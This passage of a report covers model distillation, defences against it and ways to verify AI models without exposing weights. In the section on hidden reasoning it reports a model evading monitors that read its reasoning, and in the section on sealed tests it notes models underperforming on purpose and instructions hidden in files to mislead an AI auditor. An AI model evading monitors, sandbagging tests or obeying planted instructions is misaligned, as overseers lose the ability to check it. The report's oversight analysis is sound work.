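Noise also causes problems for applicants and auditors. If the lender bases decisions on the noisy figure, it will refuse an applicant with a true probability of 52% about a third of the time. An auditor who wants to detect a difference of one percentage point between a northerner and an otherwise identical southerner would need about 200 noisy answers for each, instead of one exact answer for each.

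### Limits on the number of queries

A limit on queries works best when each answer reveals little. A limit of 1,000 queries a day can't stop someone from recovering the loan model, which takes only a moment even when the outputs are rounded. Under the same limit, recovering the digit-reading network, which took three million queries, would take about eight years, and the label-only extraction, which took 106 billion, would take about 290,000 years.

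These figures assume one account. Anthropic found one proxy network, a service that resells access to Claude, running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. With that many accounts and the same daily limit, the eight years would fall to less than four hours and the 290,000 years to about 15 years. Distillation needs far fewer queries. The student model in *s1* was trained on 1,000 examples, which one account could collect in a day, and 20,000 accounts could collect DeepSeek's 800,000 examples in about an hour. A limit low enough to prevent that would also shut out ordinary business customers.

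A daily limit on prompts per account would affect an auditor at least as much as a copier, because an auditor usually works from one account under a real name. To have a good chance of finding a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million, an auditor needs to send three million prompts, which would take about eight years at 1,000 a day.

### Hiding the reasoning

For a language model, the reasoning trace is probably the most valuable output to protect, which is why providers usually show only a summary. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic tested how much this hinders copying. A student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. The 8.6-point gap suggests that hiding the traces protects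 some skill. The scores do not show how much the student learned from the summaries, because that depends on its score before training. In OpenAI's earlier experiments, exact traces also worked better on long tasks, but Javaheri and colleagues found that students could do nearly as well with material rebuilt from summaries.

Hiding the trace from the screen is not enough, because the model still has to refer to its earlier reasoning during a long task. Both companies therefore control what customers can do with that reasoning. O'Shei (2026) explains in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI ties each piece of protected reasoning to the messages that came before it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the system drops the reasoning that followed. Classifiers also check what the model sends to outside tools.

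Anthropic's version, "preserved thinking", stops accounts opened after August 31, 2026 from editing the history of a conversation with its newest large models. Older Claude models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced for it. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests.

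### What the 2026 figures measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) gives "early evidence" that the company's new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. This figure refers only to reasoning tokens. Reuters quotes the company as saying that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer of these tokens than before.

The figure therefore describes real attacks, which makes it more informative than a laboratory test. But Anthropic can count only the distillers it recognises, so its count would fall if some of them moved to unidentified accounts and kept collecting traces. The count also leaves out final answers and summaries, from which a student model can still learn, and it does not measure whether any copied model became worse.

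Even a 99% cut may leave enough to be useful. One percent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in two weeks of July is about 121,000. Ten percent is 1.2 million, which is more than DeepSeek needed to train its R1 students. The comparison is rough because many exchanges yielded no reasoning trace. Still, it shows that the difference between a 90% and a 99% cut matters a great deal, and Anthropic's estimate covers that whole range.

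OpenAI published a different kind of measurement in November. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a short Chinese news item, reports two pairs of success rates from tests with six attacking models. The first pair is for extracting reasoning from earlier requests, and the second is for extracting reasoning about the current request. According to 日本時事新聞, the first pair compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the rates are averages over in-house tests. The last two columns of the table show the average number of attempts needed to get 1,000 traces if every attempt had the same chance of success.

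| Reasoning the attack seeks | Success before | Success after | Attempts before | Attempts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% | About 1,900 | 500,000 |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | About 4,400 | About 111,000 |

In these tests, the new protections made extraction 270 times as hard in the first case and about 25 times as hard in the second. The extra attempts also give OpenAI more chances to notice the attacker and close the account. Reasoning about the current request is now less well protected.

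However, an average can hide a method that still works. If OpenAI tried 50 methods equally often, and 49 always failed while one succeeded 10% of the time, the average would also be 0.2%. A copier who found the successful method would use only that one. The tests also cover only attacks that OpenAI's six models tried, and people may invent others. Neither OpenAI's figure nor Anthropic's covers students trained on answers and summaries. The two companies' results are not comparable, because Anthropic counted tokens that real distillers took, while OpenAI counted successes in its own simulated attacks.

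### Altering the traces

Another approach is to show users a reasoning trace but make it poor training material. Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this as the model generates the trace. They argue that the threat of distillation encourages providers to hide token probabilities and summarise reasoning, so a trace that is safe to publish would let users keep more of this information.

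Their method uses a second model, the proxy student, to estimate how much harm each possible next token would do to a student that trained on it. It then makes the harmful tokens somewhat more likely. In simplified form,

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(λ × harm)

Here λ sets the strength of the alteration, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to total 100%. Suppose the model would write "therefore" 60% of the time and "hence" 40% of the time, and that λ × harm is zero for "therefore" and 0.7 for "hence". Since e^0.7 is about 2, the alteration doubles the weight of "hence", and its share rises to 57% after rescaling. Both words remain plausible, so the model can still reach the right answer, but over thousands of tokens these changes make the trace worse for training a student model.

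The proxy must represent students that the provider has never seen, and running it alongside the main model takes extra computation. The traces can also become unpleasant to read. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switched to another language when the question was in English. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes ungrammatical sentences, nonsense tokens and endless repetition. It also reports that a related method, which retrains the teacher itself, produces traces that abruptly change subject. Checking only whether the final answer is correct would not detect any of these problems.

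Later methods try to keep the text readable. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma and colleagues (2026) let the model finish its trace, then have a second language model rewrite it according to instructions. They also tried calculating the changes from gradients, but present the written instructions as more practical. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) likewise rewrites finished traces, so the teacher's own answers are unaffected, and reports success against students of up to 32 billion parameters.

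Such protection may not last long. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, with a teacher model of 1.5 billion parameters and a student model of 0.5 billion, and trained the student with reinforcement learning after distillation. They conclude that reinforcement learning easily breaks defences of this kind. Their models were tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for student models at a leading laboratory. Haghifam and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026, finding that student models can undo the protection if their training adapts to it. This is to be expected, because the provider must choose its alterations before it knows how the copier will train, and the copier can respond to them. If a defence fails whenever the copier responds, it mainly deters careless copiers.

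Altered traces may also be worse for an inspector than hidden ones, because an altered trace wrongly appears to be a full record of how the model reached its answer, while a summary is openly incomplete. *Hiding in Plain Sight* is the most extreme case. Its method changes the sentences that most influence the rest of the reasoning, and it limits how noticeable the changes may be. An auditor would most want to read those sentences, and would have no way of knowing that the provider had tampered with them. A provider that uses such methods should at least tell its auditors.

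### Watermarks and other signs of copying

Watermarking is meant to detect copying, not to degrade the student model. It leaves a pattern in the teacher's text that the student may learn and that the provider can later look for in the student's output. Ma and colleagues also use their instruction-based rewriting for this purpose.

In a simple watermark, the provider uses a secret key to divide all words into two equal groups and has its model slightly prefer the first. Ordinary text draws 50% of its words from each group on average. Suppose a suspected copy uses words from the first group 52% of the time over 10,000 words. If each word were an independent draw, the standard deviation of the share would be 0.5 / √10,000, or half a percentage point, so the excess is four standard deviations. Chance would produce an excess that large about once in 30,000 tests. Over 100 words, the standard deviation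 would be five percentage points, so a 52% share would be well within chance variation.

Providers can also look for signs of copying that they did not plant. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) presents a method that checks whether a model was trained on particular questions by scoring its responses to them. On the data from *s1*, when given one question used in training and one that was not, the method ranked them correctly 91.8% of the time. When set to flag 1% of unseen questions by mistake, it caught 47% of those used in training.

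This is strong evidence about a whole collection of questions but much weaker evidence about any single one. If a provider tested 1,000 questions, the method would flag about 470 if the suspect had trained on them and about ten if it had not. If the suspect had trained on only 1,000 questions from a list of 100,000, the method would flag about 470 of those and another 990 by mistake, so only about a third of the flagged questions would be correct. The provider would also have to show whose answers the suspect had learned from, since another laboratory might have used the same questions.

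Both kinds of evidence become available only after the copying has happened. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* also distinguishes between detecting distillation afterwards and interfering with it. A watermark may still deter a firm that has a reputation or assets to lose in court. It is a much weaker deterrent to a laboratory beyond the reach of the provider's courts, and nothing can remove what the student model has already learned. However, a mild watermark has very little effect on ordinary users and leaves the reasoning readable.

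### Detecting coordinated accounts

Because a single query from a copier usually looks harmless, providers look for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. One customer might well send such a prompt, but when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, Anthropic treats them as a copying campaign. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

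Anthropic responded to the February campaigns with classifiers designed to detect such patterns and with closer checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudulent users had exploited most. It also shares technical details with other laboratories and cloud companies. Detection can work while a campaign is still running. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

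The number of closed accounts has grown since then. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands linked to distillation, some within two hours of the start of an attack. OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands a week, according to DoNews. These totals measure effort more than success, because proxy networks replace banned accounts and mix distillation with unrelated customers' requests. A high weekly count could mean that detection is good or that the same operators keep coming back. A better measure would be how much data an operator collects before losing access, which is closer to what Anthropic's October figure is meant to measure.

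Detection can also flag the wrong people. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) reports on an anonymous post of November 24 on the forum Hacker News. The poster wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said that the company trains no models, and suspected that automated tests, which run every time it changes its AI settings, had triggered the accusation. Nobody has confirmed the story. The poster did not publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented by November 26.

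The suspected cause is still plausible, because software tests send many nearly identical prompts. Auditors do the same. An inspector checking a lending model for discrimination might submit thousands of copies of one application with only the address changed, and someone measuring a rare behaviour might repeat a prompt 1,000 times. Both produce the high volume, repetition and narrow focus that Anthropic lists as the hallmarks of distillation. An auditor who does not announce the test risks losing access halfway through, but announcing it gives the provider a chance to treat the account differently.

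### What the protections cost

Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Anthropic's classifier has a false-alarm rate of just under 0.1%, so it could wrongly block nearly 1,000 of every million legitimate requests, and customers would have to pay for those blocked requests. 许 notes that some developers also had to rewrite software that relied on editing Claude's conversation history.

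The provider loses money as well. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' paid traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. A provider that does nothing keeps these customers, so competition discourages strong protection. Distillers can also move to whichever capable model has the weakest defences. Anthropic therefore urges other developers to adopt similar measures, which would also keep it from being the only company to lose this revenue.

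The loss of visible reasoning is harder to measure. O’Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to supervise AI agents, since the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions is often in its reasoning. A customer who sees only actions may not notice the problem until the agent has deleted something. The earlier experiments with planted biases support this objection, because biases tended to be easier to find in models that reasoned about them openly.

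Outsiders lose less when a company hides a model's reasoning trace if models learn to keep their intentions out of it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points to OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, but thinks that monitors who see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

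The company that runs the model can still read the full traces. Its customers, and any journalist or researcher with an ordinary account, must rely on a summary written by the company's own system and cannot check what it left out. Giving selected auditors the full traces would restore much of what outsiders have lost, but it would also give more people access to the material that copiers most want.

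## How can an inspector check a model without being able to copy it?

Nuclear weapons inspectors have long faced the same problem. They can confirm that a container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal the warhead's design. Engineers therefore developed the information barrier, a sealed computer that analyses the measurement and shows the inspector only a verdict, such as a green or red light. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two examples. CIVET runs jointly developed software on hardware simple enough for both sides to examine. TRIS uses custom electronics that perform only one kind of comparison.

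The host country worries that such a box will leak the measurement, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to always show green. An AI developer and an inspector can distrust each other in the same way, and they can use the same remedy of running the check where neither can interfere and releasing only the result.

The comparison with warhead inspection fails in other respects. A warhead inspection has to answer one fixed question, which a very simple computer can do, while testing a large language model takes billions of calculations on chips that neither side can fully examine. According to Cankaya, three decades of research on nuclear inspection have produced only the most minimal mutually trusted electronics. Leaked weights would also be more damaging than a leaked radiation measurement, because a complete copy of the weights is the model itself. And the developer can change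 the weights minutes after the inspector leaves.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the same chips can train medical models or cyberweapons. Inspectors would have to judge whether a model's abilities are dangerous, which is harder than detecting a banned substance.

### How much a score gives away

Suppose a regulator wants to know how well a language model answers 1,000 questions about dangerous chemicals. The regulator keeps the questions secret because the developer could otherwise train the model to fail them, and the developer won't release the model's weights.

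The developer and the regulator first commit to their files with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) gives the example of the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words become a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter would produce a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. The developer hands over the hash of the weights in exchange for the hash of the regulator's questions. Before hashing the questions, the regulator adds a long random number to the file so that the developer can't confirm guesses about its contents. Both then load their files onto a sealed machine, which recalculates the two hashes, runs the model on the questions, marks the answers, releases the number correct and erases everything else.

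The score can take 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000, so it carries at most log₂ 1,001 = 9.97 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The limit rises quickly if the machine releases more output. The last row of the table assumes answers of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

| What the machine releases | Most bits per test | Most bits after 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 1,000 |
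| Number of correct answers | 9.97 | 9,970 |
| The option chosen for each question, out of four | 2,000 | 2 million |
| The full text of every answer | 7.8 million | 7.8 billion |

A model with seven billion 16-bit parameters contains 112 billion bits, so extracting the weights through scores would take more than 11 billion tests. The loan model's three parameters, stored as 32-bit numbers, total 96 bits and would fit in ten scores. Releasing only scores therefore protects the weights of large models well but hardly protects those of very small ones. Short secrets remain exposed even in a large system. For example, a hidden prompt of 1,000 characters takes up 8,000 bits, or about 800 scores.

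After k tests the limit is 9.97k bits, whether or not the inspector chooses each test based on the last result. But adapting the tests makes each bit more useful. The halving search finds the loan model's income limit of $25,000 to the dollar with 17 verdicts, while an inspector with a list fixed in advance would have to ask about nearly every income up to $100,000. Overlapping tests also reveal single answers. If the model scores 713 on all 1,000 questions, and 712 when the inspector leaves out the last one, it answered that question correctly.

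The two sides therefore have to agree beforehand on the number of tests and the program that scores them. An inspector who could run any program on the weights could write one that reports a pass whenever a chosen bit of a chosen weight is 1. Cankaya notes that an inspector's device could also be designed to produce wrong results, leaking one bit each time, and proposes that the parties investigate if the number of faults exceeds a set limit.

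The developer can also exploit repeated tests by resubmitting altered models until one scores lower on the same questions, so the regulator needs new questions each time. The regulator also can't tell from a good result whether customers use the committed model or whether the model underperformed on purpose.

### Supervised rooms

The least technical arrangement is to have inspectors work in a room the developer controls. The developer puts the material on a computer with no network connection, bans phones and cameras, watches the inspectors and limits what they may write down. Authors suing OpenAI in California agreed to terms of this kind in September 2024 for an inspection of its training data at an office in San Francisco. Inspectors can still take away what they remember or write in their notes. This is little information compared with a set of weights, but it may include a valuable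 training method.

The New York Times and other newspapers, which accuse OpenAI of training on their articles without permission, searched its training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In a letter to the court in November 2024, their lawyers wrote that after more than 150 hours of searching, OpenAI engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, so it no longer showed where the company had used the articles. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional. OpenAI replied that a settings change requested by the newspapers had caused the problem, and denied that any files were lost.

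Whoever was right, the inspectors had to work on a machine that the other side controlled. They also had to trust that the data on it were complete, because working in a supervised room does not by itself let inspectors verify that.

The newspapers also wanted ChatGPT's logs, which contained users' private conversations, to see how users obtained the newspapers' articles through it. OpenAI proposed to search a sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only the relevant ones, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Conversations that did not reproduce any articles could still bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use. A filtered set would also have made the newspapers depend on OpenAI's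 search terms. Producing the whole sample put users' privacy at risk, because a conversation can still contain details that identify its author after names are removed.

### Confidential computing

A chip can take over some of the guard's work. In confidential computing, a processor sets aside an area of memory called an enclave and encrypts it, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The processor hashes the program in the enclave and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer and the inspector check this signature, called an attestation, and only then send the enclave the keys that unlock the weights and the questions. The enclave runs the test and releases the score.

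The attestation proves that a particular program ran on a genuine chip, at close to normal speed, but not whether the program is a good test. Timing, power use and the released results can still leak information.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer and the enclave's design, and must also worry about whoever houses the machine. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation, although most such attacks damage the chip in ways a later examination could detect. These risks may be acceptable between a company and its own regulator. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial chips to withstand foreign governments, or even the manufacturer's own government.

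In an early pilot, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to run an evaluation inside an enclave. They used GPT-2, a small model with public weights, instead of a secret one, so the pilot tested the procedure more than its resistance to attack.

### Checking training by repeating parts of it

A sealed test shows what a model does, but a regulator may also need to know how the developer trained it. Retraining the whole model is too expensive and, as the earlier reruns showed, does not reproduce the original. But rerunning a short stretch of training gives results close to the original's, so an inspector can repeat a few stretches chosen at random.

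In Shavit's design, software built into each AI chip pauses the chip at random moments, copies the weights it holds and stores a hash of them. If the timing were predictable, the developer could swap in false weights just before each copy. For every training run, the developer keeps a transcript containing the data, the settings and regular checkpoints of the weights, and gives the inspector only hashes of it. The inspector later picks chips at random and asks the developer which transcript explains each stored hash.

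To check a transcript, the developer and the inspector use a small group of computers that they both trust and have cut off from all networks. The developer loads the real files, which must match the hashes. The computers start from one checkpoint, train on the declared data and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If the two are close enough, that part of the training run passes. The inspector learns whether the transcript passes these checks and whether the run followed the agreed rules, without seeing the data or the weights.

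Shavit estimates that detecting a training run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, among ten million chips, would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would require about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes a complete register of who owns which chips. Many existing chips also lack the necessary security features, and nobody has proved that inspectors would catch every false transcript a determined developer could invent.

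Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to make false transcripts harder to invent. They calculate the random seed from hashes of all the training data, and the seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document gives a completely different order. A developer who trained on one dataset would therefore need an infeasible amount of guessing to find another that fits the same checkpoints.

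They also found a cheap sign that a model really did train on a passage at the declared time. Define

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

If the loss on unseen text is 3.0 at two successive checkpoints while the loss on the passage falls from 3.0 to 2.8, memorisation has risen from 0 to 0.2. In tests on GPT-2 and on Pythia models of up to one billion parameters, memorisation was highest, on average, at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage. Checking 1% of the data this way takes 1.3% as much computation as the original training run. The test detected fake checkpoints that the researchers had made by averaging real ones, and it also detected when a developer had skipped part of the declared data.

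Testing passages cannot reveal undeclared data, because the inspector doesn't know which passages to test. Retraining the model on a stretch of its declared data can reveal such additions. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of text from a different source to one stretch of GPT-2's training, the weights from the repeated training no longer matched the originals. But the inspector has to pick the right stretch, and they acknowledge that the method misses small additions, including planted backdoors and copyrighted works. It would therefore not have settled the newspapers' dispute with OpenAI. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist in advance. As tested, the method lets the inspector see the weights, data and code, so keeping them secret requires a trusted group of computers like Shavit's.

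### Proving an answer without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a trusted machine. The developer commits to the weights, runs the model and publishes the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

The software first turns the model's calculation into equations between whole numbers. The checker tests these equations at random points, because checking every one would mean repeating the whole calculation and seeing the weights. Suppose a developer falsely claims that (x + 2)(x + 3) = x² + 6x + 5. The correct result is x² + 5x + 6, which equals the claimed result only at x = 1. A checker who picks x at random from two billion numbers will almost certainly expose the false claim with one test. Xia and colleagues describe how a method called sumcheck applies this idea to sums, which make up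 most of a neural network's calculation. Checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n short rounds of random challenges, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the developer proves that every input and output appears in an agreed table. Random numbers mask whatever the developer has to reveal.

The table below gives published results for several systems. Each ran on a single graphics processor, but the tasks and the strength of the guarantees differ, so the times can't be used to rank the systems.

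| System | What it proves | Largest model (parameters) | Reported time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass through a text | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| FlashProve | By default, the next token after a text | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 220 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | A whole reply | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
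| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds, depending on model size | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | A model's result on text the auditor chose | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Yes |

FlashProve is Anthropic's prototype for provable inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that provable inference could help verify agreements to slow AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's extra cost at 70 to 95 times that of running the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports an extra cost of 41 to 50 times for Sable, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens.

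Each Sable proof reveals more values calculated from the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover the weights. One processor could produce that many in three weeks. Solberg therefore intends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but it does not check the random choice of tokens that chatbots normally make, or detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

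Both systems prove that an answer came from a whole-number version of the model, whose outputs can differ from those of the ordinary version. For one 32-billion-parameter model, Solberg found that the two versions had the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, or the proof would cover a different model from the one they use. Cankaya notes that most such systems also require the provider to publish the architecture.

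*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to the regulator's test on 1,000 questions, because it certifies how a committed model performs on inputs an auditor chooses. The researchers estimated its running time by timing separate operations on artificial numbers and adding up the times. The developer must see the auditor's inputs to produce the proof, so the regulator can use the questions only once.

Proving every reply would take too much computing power for a large service, so an inspector would demand proofs for a random sample. Cankaya imagines a company with 200,000 AI chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. At zkLLM's speed, 100 of those chips could prove about 11,000 replies a day. If all of those proofs passed, the inspector could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of all replies, or about 4.8 million a day, broke the rules. The audit would catch a company that routinely substituted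 a cheaper model, but it could easily miss a small secret project.

### Publishing statistics about people

An inspection can also leak personal data, for example if a regulator publishes how many applicants a lender refused in each district. Someone who knows every applicant in a district but one could work out the decision on the last. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to each published figure. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two files D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S,

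P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including a person in the file can raise the chance of any published result by at most 10.5%. For a count, the regulator can achieve this by adding noise from the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell shape, with a scale of 1/ε = 10. The published count will then be within 30 of the true one 95% of the time. For Rotterdam's 52 people under 27, it would usually fall between 22 and 82, so a reader could still see that the number was far below the 880 in a representative sample.

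The guarantee weakens with each additional figure because the values of ε add up. After 100 figures at 0.1 each, the total is 10, and a bound of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, protects almost nobody. The regulator therefore has to set a total budget for ε and stop when it runs out.

Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset, but a published figure can still reveal something about the model. Readers also have to trust whoever adds the noise, since a lender could alter an embarrassing result and call the change noise. Xia and colleagues describe VeriDP, which proves cryptographically that a developer added the declared noise at each step of private training, though so far only for models of up to 11.2 million parameters.

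### Designs for treaty inspection

A treaty inspector cannot rely on a court to punish a host that cheats, and the host may be a government with skilled hackers. Mittelsteadt considers a narrow case, a treaty that forbids AI to decide when a military drone fires. The inspectors would examine only the parts of the drone that matter, called verification zones. The rest stays secret in quarantine zones, which the inspectors assume contain AI. A checkpoint in the software controls what passes between the two kinds of zone. It might let a navigation AI send coordinates to the weapons system but block an order to fire. The inspectors trace where firing orders can come from, and the drone passes inspection only if those orders lead back to a human. The inspectors keep a hash of the code they examined so that at the next visit they can tell whether it has changed.

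Most existing weapons cannot be divided so cleanly into zones, and Mittelsteadt expects that states would have to spend many years redesigning them. Opening the zones could also help hackers. The test is narrow too, because a drone would pass even if its operator automatically approved every target the AI suggested.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, address large-scale training and use of AI. An inspector would have to confirm that declared uses follow the rules and that there are no undeclared ones. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence:

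- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power a data centre uses
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The last three need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how well they keep it secret. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The unsolved problems include building computers that both sides can secure and detecting data or code designed to pass a partial re-execution. Using power measurements is also difficult because the inspector has to know how much computing an honest workload would get from the same electricity.

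Cankaya's design for MIRI develops the second layer and is meant to work without any chip that both sides must trust. Devices on the network cables of a data centre hash all the traffic that enters and leaves. They send only the hashes to the inspector, while the host stores the traffic. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the host must load the matching traffic into a sealed room inside the data centre. The room holds at least three separate computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each repeats the model's calculation and checks it against the rules, and a verdict leaves the room only if all of them agree.

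The inspector's computer may need fast commercial chips that the inspector does not trust. The computer gives these chips the inputs but not the host's claimed answer, so they cannot repeat it. To stop hidden signals, the host's equipment converts each outgoing message from light to electricity, then sends it out as new light with altered timing. Glass splitters let both sides see the message before and after this step, and are simple enough for either side to check under a microscope.

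The design would work with existing chips, but nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya lists many open questions, including how to install and power the devices securely, and how to tell a deliberate violation from a faulty component. The host must also record details such as how many requests the chips processed together, so that a calculation can be repeated exactly. Hidden radio or power-line signals could bypass the cables, and Cankaya thinks limiting them to less than a few thousand bits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. A thousand bits a second can still carry 125 characters of text each second, which is enough for one person to use a forbidden model in secret but far too little to run a large service. In the sealed room, even a few leaked bits could matter because the inspector's computer handles the host's weights there.

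Someone would also have to employ the inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that states inspected each other directly in 95% of the mechanisms in two-party treaties, while treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors about half the time. For AI, they recommend a new international body that would monitor continuously and visit when something looks wrong. It would have trouble competing on salary, since existing agencies pay inspectors $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

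### What a sealed inspection can miss

Some arms control experts argue that inspectors can verify a system only with full access to its software, because any part left closed could hide a forbidden program. Mittelsteadt replies that full access is politically unlikely and that inspectors couldn't understand all the code anyway. These are good reasons to accept partial access, but they don't rule out a forbidden program in the part left closed.

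The more serious loss is that an inspector using a sealed test can't follow up a clue, because all the questions are written beforehand. In *AuditBench*, invented Anthropic employees revealed one model's bias, and no list of prepared questions would have produced them. A pass or fail result also could not have conveyed the withheld examples that worsened METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring.

Cankaya proposes to recover some of this by keeping the evidence and examining it again as better tools appear. A cheat would then have to anticipate every future test. The sealed room could also hold an AI inspector that reads freely but reports very little. In one such system, Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files but can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which reveals at most two bits per question. The human inspector can follow up a clue with another question, but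 each question uses up more of the agreed limit on leaks. A host could also hide instructions in the files to mislead the AI auditor.

Sealed methods are therefore best suited to checking a specific claim, such as which model gave an answer or what score it reached. Finding problems that nobody has described yet requires people who can explore the model freely. A developer could admit a few of them to a supervised room and use sealed tests on a much larger scale to help them decide where to look. The developer would then have to trust them with what they learn, since hashes and enclaves can't erase what people remember.

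## What may an inspector lawfully demand, keep and reveal?

Where technical safeguards fall short, developers depend on the law to keep their models private. The law can forbid outsiders from working out or passing on what a developer wants to hide, but it can also force the developer to show them that information.

### When working out a secret is legal

A trade secret is information that a business protects by keeping it hidden instead of registering it. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets three conditions. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who work with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. US federal law uses a similar test. The loan model's parameters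 would qualify if rivals could profit from them and the lender restricted access to the file, but not once the lender published them.

A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention, even if they made it independently, but the holder must publish the invention and the patent expires. A trade secret can last indefinitely, but the law protects it only against people who obtain, use or disclose it wrongfully. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court listed reverse engineering among the fair ways to discover a trade secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes reverse engineering from "improper means", which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. The EU's trade secrets directive allows people to study, take apart or test a product that is publicly available or that they lawfully possess, unless a valid legal duty prevents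 them.

If the lender sold its model as a program on a disc, a buyer who recovered the three parameters with three queries would normally have broken neither law, whether the buyer was a regulator or a rival.

US courts have enforced licence terms that ban reverse engineering, for example in *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003). In the EU, by contrast, the 2009 Software Directive lets anyone entitled to use a copy of a program study how it works while running it, and voids any contract term that forbids this.

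### Models behind a login

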